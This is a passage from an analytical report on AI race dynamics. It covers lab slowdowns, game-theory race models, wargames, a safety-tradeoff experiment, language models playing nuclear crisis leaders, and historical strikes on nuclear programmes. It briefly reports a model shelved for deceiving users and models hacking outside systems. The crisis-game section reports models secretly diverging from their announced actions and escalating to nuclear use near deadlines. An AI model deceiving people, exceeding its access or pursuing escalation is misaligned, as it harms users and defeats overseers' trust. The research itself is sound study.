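Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply was three words long and endorsed no particular policy.

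In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI may have put safety ahead of speed, but a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and the company released a successor in November. By contrast, Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

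Anthropic's delay is the clearest act of restraint. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

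The formula of Roussel and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much such a delay reduces a company's expected payoff. Suppose a company is three months ahead, the scale of luck is also three months, and the delay takes the full six weeks off its lead. Its chance of finishing first falls from 73 to 63 percent. If first place is worth 100 more than second, the delay reduces the company's expected payoff by about 10. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would reduce the company's payoff by 1,000 by at least one percentage point.

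However, outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that its products arrived on schedule. The post accepts that there was probably some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much harm, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic appears to have given up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei later said had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

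The delay may also serve Anthropic's own interests. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal the model's weights, which protects the value of coming first. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that companies could slow down without anyone's permission and had a selfish reason to do so, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Anthropic has decided not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is thus willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too.

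Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would do so, because each would rather have a rule that binds everyone than stay in a race it cannot safely leave. The three labs in Gan's model would also call for such regulation.

Sacks had a different explanation, which he called "regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, likewise argued that rules only the richest labs could afford would keep out newcomers. A company that wanted to escape a dangerous race might support the same bill as one that wanted to shut out competitors. Their responses to an equally strict rule that was cheaper to comply with would reveal more about their motives, since only the company trying to shut out competitors would lose by it.

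### Which models leave room for a leader to slow down?

The one-shot RAND model rules out restraint by one side alone. But the model has only two speeds, and a six-week delay may be a small variation within the faster one.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can pause while the laggard races, but in the earlier example it needs a lead of six months rather than three to do so. Amodei says American companies' lead is usually closer to three months.

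Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may slow down until its rival catches up, fits the events best. Amodei similarly hopes for a coordinated slowdown that gives up neither commercial advantage nor the American lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a complete stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But in the model, a pause helps only if the leader is clearly ahead, so a pause by Anthropic alone would do little to reduce the danger if Google or OpenAI is level with it.

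In Tan's model, a company would not wait to deploy if it had a decisive system and expected its rival to deploy at once. The model has not yet had a real test, because releasing today's models does not end the contest, and a company that waits can lose some sales without losing everything. Anthropic is holding back general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, but for this reason its decision does not contradict the model.

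The models also differ on how far rivals would follow a cautious company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan. So far, rivals have matched the less demanding part of Anthropic's programme. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither it nor Anthropic has given them full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. Google's releases in October and November are little evidence of its response, since it must have started training those models earlier.

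Amodei's theory, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that rivals copy good behaviour. He reports that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also induces others to race to superintelligence. In Richardson's terms, rivals react separately to Anthropic's safety and to its speed. Whether Anthropic's presence makes the industry safer depends on which reaction is stronger, and nobody has measured either.

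### Telling the games apart

A state or company that keeps developing AI at full speed may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may be in a coordination game and distrust its rival. It may also not be racing at all, if it would build the same systems at the same pace without a rival. Its reaction to certain events would help show which explanation is right.

| Event | Prisoner's dilemma | Failed coordination | No race |
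|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm that the rival has slowed, though it could speed up again | Keeps going | Slows down | Keeps going |
| The rival gives up for good | Slows down | Slows down | Keeps going |
| New evidence raises K slightly | Keeps going | Slows down with less trust than before | Slows down only if its own project looks less safe |

Neither government has been able to confirm that the other has slowed, so nobody has observed how either would respond. That response would best distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government would keep racing, from a failure of trust, in which it would slow down too. Trump's statements point towards a prisoner's dilemma, because they describe a large prize and a small danger, which would make racing the better choice whatever the other side did. But a president may talk about winning for other reasons, and Trump has said that he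 would rather not open American AI to China while America leads.

The models can be tested on companies sooner than on governments. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm whether it has delayed training. If OpenAI or Google then postponed a planned training run and cited that confirmation as the reason, this would suggest that their earlier speed resulted from a failure to coordinate. If Anthropic instead began training in January with its security work unfinished because a rival had caught up, it would be trading safety for speed.

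Internal schedules would be better evidence than public statements. OpenAI's "Code Red" over Google's Gemini is good evidence that it reacts to rivals. Records of which safety tests it shortened or kept afterwards would show whether the reaction also made its models more dangerous.

A large increase in China's supply of advanced chips might be the most informative event there. If developers used the chips mainly to serve customers, the government's emphasis on adoption would look like a real preference. If the government quickly directed them to a few enormous training runs, the chip shortage would better explain its apparent restraint.

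## What have wargames, experiments and historical cases shown?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project or deploy an unsafe system to keep the rival from going first. Researchers have instead used wargames and experiments to study how officials, volunteers and language models make these decisions. Governments have several times faced a similar decision in real life, about whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme.

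### A losing side that uses force

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build "radically transformative AI". It typically has four teams, which play governments and AI companies (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Its evidence is what the game's three lead facilitators remembered when an outside specialist questioned them, so it describes results as happening "often" or "generally" and doesn't count how many games ended in war.

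In these games, technology companies usually race, and they often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. They then tend to side with their own country's government, which lends some support to models that treat each country as a single player. When one bloc is about to win, the lagging bloc often launches a preventive military attack to stop the leader from deploying its system. The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI.

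Burdette and Demelash instead expect that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two findings may be compatible, because several teams in Intelligence Rising often reach transformative AI at the same time, so few would hold a monopoly long enough to fight for it.

If simultaneous finishes are likely in reality, the first-mover advantage is small. But a game's rules determine how easily a trailing team can catch up, so simultaneous finishes in a game may reflect its rules. The finding that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it agrees with MIRI's view of sabotage, but it may also reflect the rules, because the designers had to decide how much a lost shipment of chips would matter before play began.

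The players' own choices are better evidence. Players chose to attempt the theft of model weights or algorithms, which was among the most common events in all the games. But people who volunteer for a game about catastrophic AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of it. The facilitators also noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. A player with no experience of Chinese politics would presumably find it harder still to act as the Chinese government would.

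### Advising an American president

RAND has a larger programme of games, called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. That works out at about 13 players per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which participants advise the US president during a crisis. Intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about humanity wanted to speed up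 American AI or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues would produce this pattern if people put different values of A − B and K into it. However, the beliefs may not have caused the recommendations. Someone who already wanted to confront China might have found it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage.

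Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, brings players closer to a preventive attack. China has an AI system that repairs software so quickly that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and nobody can prove who launched them. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on six sessions in 2025, many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and several spoke of "use-it-or-lose-it".

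Players in that scenario had a reason to act before they lost access, just as Norland in the two-period model has a reason to attack before Westmark finishes hardening its defences. The players were also unsure how capable the Chinese system was and how far comparable American systems had got, so they favoured risky action without knowing whether they were behind. But all of them were playing American officials, and they could recommend sabotage without having to live with any retaliation.

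RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirs up American anger about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The designers wrote that attack into the story rather than leaving the choice to players, so it is not evidence of whether China would attack. The players' difficulty in working out who was responsible is more informative, because a saboteur who expects slow attribution has less reason to fear retaliation, which lowers k, the cost of attacking.

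### Games about AGI and preventive action

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI would affect relations between states. Players face the decisions of national leaders bringing AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Most race models stop when AGI arrives and assign a payoff of A to the winner and B to the loser. A game that continues past that point can suggest what would go into those payoffs, such as how quickly a second country could put AGI to use.

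Breakwater is the RAND game closest to the theory of preventive war. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND uses it to study when competitors would use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival's AI progress. RAND also uses it to study how beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its results from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

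A game like Breakwater could test the two-period model if its designers varied one belief at a time. They could tell half the groups that the rival would almost certainly complete AGI before the next turn, and the other half that the chance was 20 percent. In the earlier example, Norland attacks only if that chance is above 65 percent, so the model predicts attacks from the first set of groups and very few from the second. If both sets attacked equally often, something other than the expected shift in power would explain their decisions.

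### Why a wargame does not give a probability

If six groups play a wargame and all six attack, that does not show that war is nearly certain. Even if such groups attacked only 61 percent of the time, all six would still attack about once in twenty tries. More plays would reduce this uncertainty, but the main problem is that the result only describes how such people behave in that scenario. Estimating the probability of war would also require knowing how likely the scenario is and whether real leaders would behave like the players.

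War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, which control variables, run at scale and test specific hypotheses. RAND's AGI exercises are mostly exploratory, and Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Such games are useful for finding possibilities that a modeller has left out. For example, players in Intelligence Rising often stole model weights, which the one-shot RAND model doesn't include as an option.

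The choice of players may also affect a wargame's results. Lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list the difference between elite and non-elite players as an open question for wargame research. Cyber Surprise had an advantage over most experiments because some of its players were former senior national security officials, but they no longer answered to voters or a president.

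### Volunteers in a race with a safety trade-off

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a much better controlled experiment. It analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online and playing in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

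A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support either of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, which were that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

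The payoffs suggest that the first failure is less damaging than it looks to models in which more danger makes racers more careful. The table gives a player's expected payoff, calculated from the rules of the experiment, against a rival who is always safe in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe in one round | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
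| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. It is the best choice at both 60 and 90 percent, so a player who understood the rules perfectly might behave the same way in both treatments. But real rivals did not always play safe, so this can be only part of the explanation.

In later analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, players responded to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to 65 percent. The result supports the idea that racing by one side leads the other to race, although earlier events in a game could have influenced both players' choices.

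The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the result was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest the opposite, that leaders were slightly more likely to continue taking risks.

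The rules also gave laggards a reason other than fear of losing to develop unsafely. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could earn an extra 1.4 points per round from unsafe development at no risk. Weak teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues take the most risk for a similar reason. A version of the experiment in which a laggard's system could also fail would help to separate the two motives.

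To explain the results, the researchers built an evolutionary model with players who were always safe, were always unsafe, or copied their rival's last move after opening with a safe or unsafe one. The model reproduces the broad pattern across risk levels, but the best-fitting version assumes that people change strategy largely at random and only weakly favour strategies with higher payoffs. The fit therefore does not show that incentives explain much of what individuals did.

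Volunteers playing for points are a poor substitute for a cabinet, and 44 percent of these came from South Africa, which is not a contender in the race to AGI. The experiment can still show whether people tend to respond to others' risk-taking by taking risks themselves when the payoffs reward it. Its larger limitation is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Without a shared catastrophe cost, K, the experiment cannot test the main prediction of the models about AGI.

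### Language models as national leaders

Officials are scarce, but researchers can have language models play a long crisis game many times in their place. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

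| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced itself, so one game changes these figures by 7 percentage points. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its attacks or threats. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no model chose any of them, and models de-escalated only by becoming less violent.

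Of these results, the effect of deadlines bears most directly on race models. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it won 75 percent of games, and its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to roughly the level of threatening a strategic attack. In one such game, it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline.

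This resembles the finding that the threat of punishment deters less as AGI approaches, because a side that strikes near the end has little retaliation to fear. But it does not match the strict theory, in which a known last round prevents cooperation from the start. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

Payne also found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. If governments behaved like this, the threats that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on could backfire. But a player could win a game with a nuclear attack, while a state deciding how to answer a threat of sabotage would have to weigh the loss of its own cities.

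### Can a language model stand in for a government?

A payoff-based model predicts the same choice regardless of the language used to describe the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether this holds for nine language models playing a contest between two fictional countries over a resource called "oranium". Only one country has nuclear weapons, and it wins by using them. The researchers changed only the language. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The benchmark also cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions.

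Comparisons between language models and people give further reason for caution. In a US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave people and models the same menus of options in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. In the first round, players on the American side were asked to choose an economic measure against China, and their choices ranged from sanctioning Communist Party members to halving semiconductor exports. Because choices vary this much, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scenario.

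Payne's finding that language models' behavior supports Schelling's ideas about commitment is also hard to interpret. The models were probably trained on a great deal of Schelling's work, so their behavior may reproduce the theory rather than independently confirm it. These studies are most useful as evidence of how the models behave, which would matter if a government relied on one for advice in a crisis.

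### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Real governments have faced a decision much like Norland's. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Programme | Possible attacker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German, in occupied Norway | Allies | Sabotage and bombing of a heavy-water plant, 1943 |
| Chinese | United States | Considered and rejected an attack, 1963–64 |
| Chinese | Soviet Union | Considered an attack, 1969 |
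| Iraqi | Iran, then Israel | Iran damaged the Osirak site in 1980; Israel destroyed the reactor in 1981 |
| Pakistani | India | Considered an attack in the 1980s |
| North Korean | United States | Considered an attack, 1994 |
| Syrian | Israel | Destroyed a reactor, 2007 |
| Iranian | Israel and the United States | Bombed several sites, June 2025 |

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is a statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000. It includes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out, because omitting them would hide the cases in which leaders chose restraint. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

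These factors suggest that governments react to who is gaining power as well as to how much. Burdette and Demelash's framework similarly considers whether leaders see conflict as inevitable. All three factors also applied to the United States and China in 1964, yet the United States did not attack. An American government study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify great political damage or military risks. This matches the case in the two-period model where power shifts too little to make an attack worthwhile. North Korea in 1994 is closer to the case where war is too destructive, since it could have retaliated against Seoul.

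Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor shows how a state may attack early because attacking later would be harder. Israel struck before the reactor began operating, partly because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material. The reactor was not about to produce a bomb, so the raid fits poorly with Bas and Coe's model, in which a state waits to attack until its rival's success seems imminent. It fits better with the reasoning of the Cyber Surprise players, who wanted to act while they still could.

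The attacks also show how hard it is to end a programme by force. After the 1981 attack, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. By comparison, the state in the earlier example of deterrence by sabotage would give up its bid only if it expected a delay of about five years.

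### How far does an AI project resemble a reactor?

None of the countries whose programmes were bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons at the time. The United States and China both do, so the Soviet decision not to attack China in 1969, after China had tested its first bombs, is more relevant than Osirak. A single case is weak evidence, and attackers have an obvious reason to act before a rival has nuclear weapons. But the record gives little support to the idea that a nuclear power would readily bomb another's data centres.

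A reactor is a single, expensive target that a country may take years to replace, but AI developers can spread their work over many data centres and copy a trained model to another site. Bombing would therefore be most effective before training was finished, which could create a deadline like the one Israel saw at Osirak. A government that feared a rival's next model might feel it had to decide whether to attack before it knew what the model could do.

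Unlike a bomb programme, a large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers while it trains a dangerous model. Attacking it would do more immediate harm to bystanders, including the attacker's own companies. But this mixed use also makes it harder for a government to prove that a project is harmless. The closest nuclear precedent may be covert sabotage such as Stuxnet, which requires no bombing and which the attacker can deny.

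### The predictions against the evidence

The formal predictions fare differently, and several have had no real test.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A larger first-mover advantage encourages racing | Two Moonshots fits, but nobody assigned the beliefs at random |
| Unsafe development by one side leads the other to follow | The online experiment supports it in an unplanned analysis |
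| Greater danger makes racers more careful | No detectable difference between private risks of 60 and 90 percent |
| Restraint weakens as the end approaches | Payne's deadlines fit in part |
| Rivals sabotage each other | Theft is common in Intelligence Rising, but governments have often decided against attacking nuclear programmes |
| Inspections make mutual restraint possible | No controlled test in these studies |
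| A large shared danger makes restraint possible | No controlled test in these studies |

In the early games of Root's series, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Intelligence Rising comes close to this in cyberspace, where espionage is generally widespread, but force in the game is mainly a last resort for the losing side. Root's models do not by themselves explain why espionage and force are used differently. A plausible reason is that stealing a model is much less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre.

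Abraham and colleagues predict that countries that agree the danger outweighs the prize can cooperate if they can verify each other's actions. Intelligence Rising offers only indirect support. Its teams found cooperation difficult even when they had agreed to slow down, because trust was hard to ensure and deception was common. This is consistent with the prediction if verification was poor, but it does not show that better verification would have solved the problem.

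The experiment on unsafe development could be adapted to test whether people who fear a shared disaster slow down or, as Tan predicts, race just as fast when they expect their rival to do the same. The paper suggests adding transparency, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown. A further change, making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, would let researchers vary K directly.
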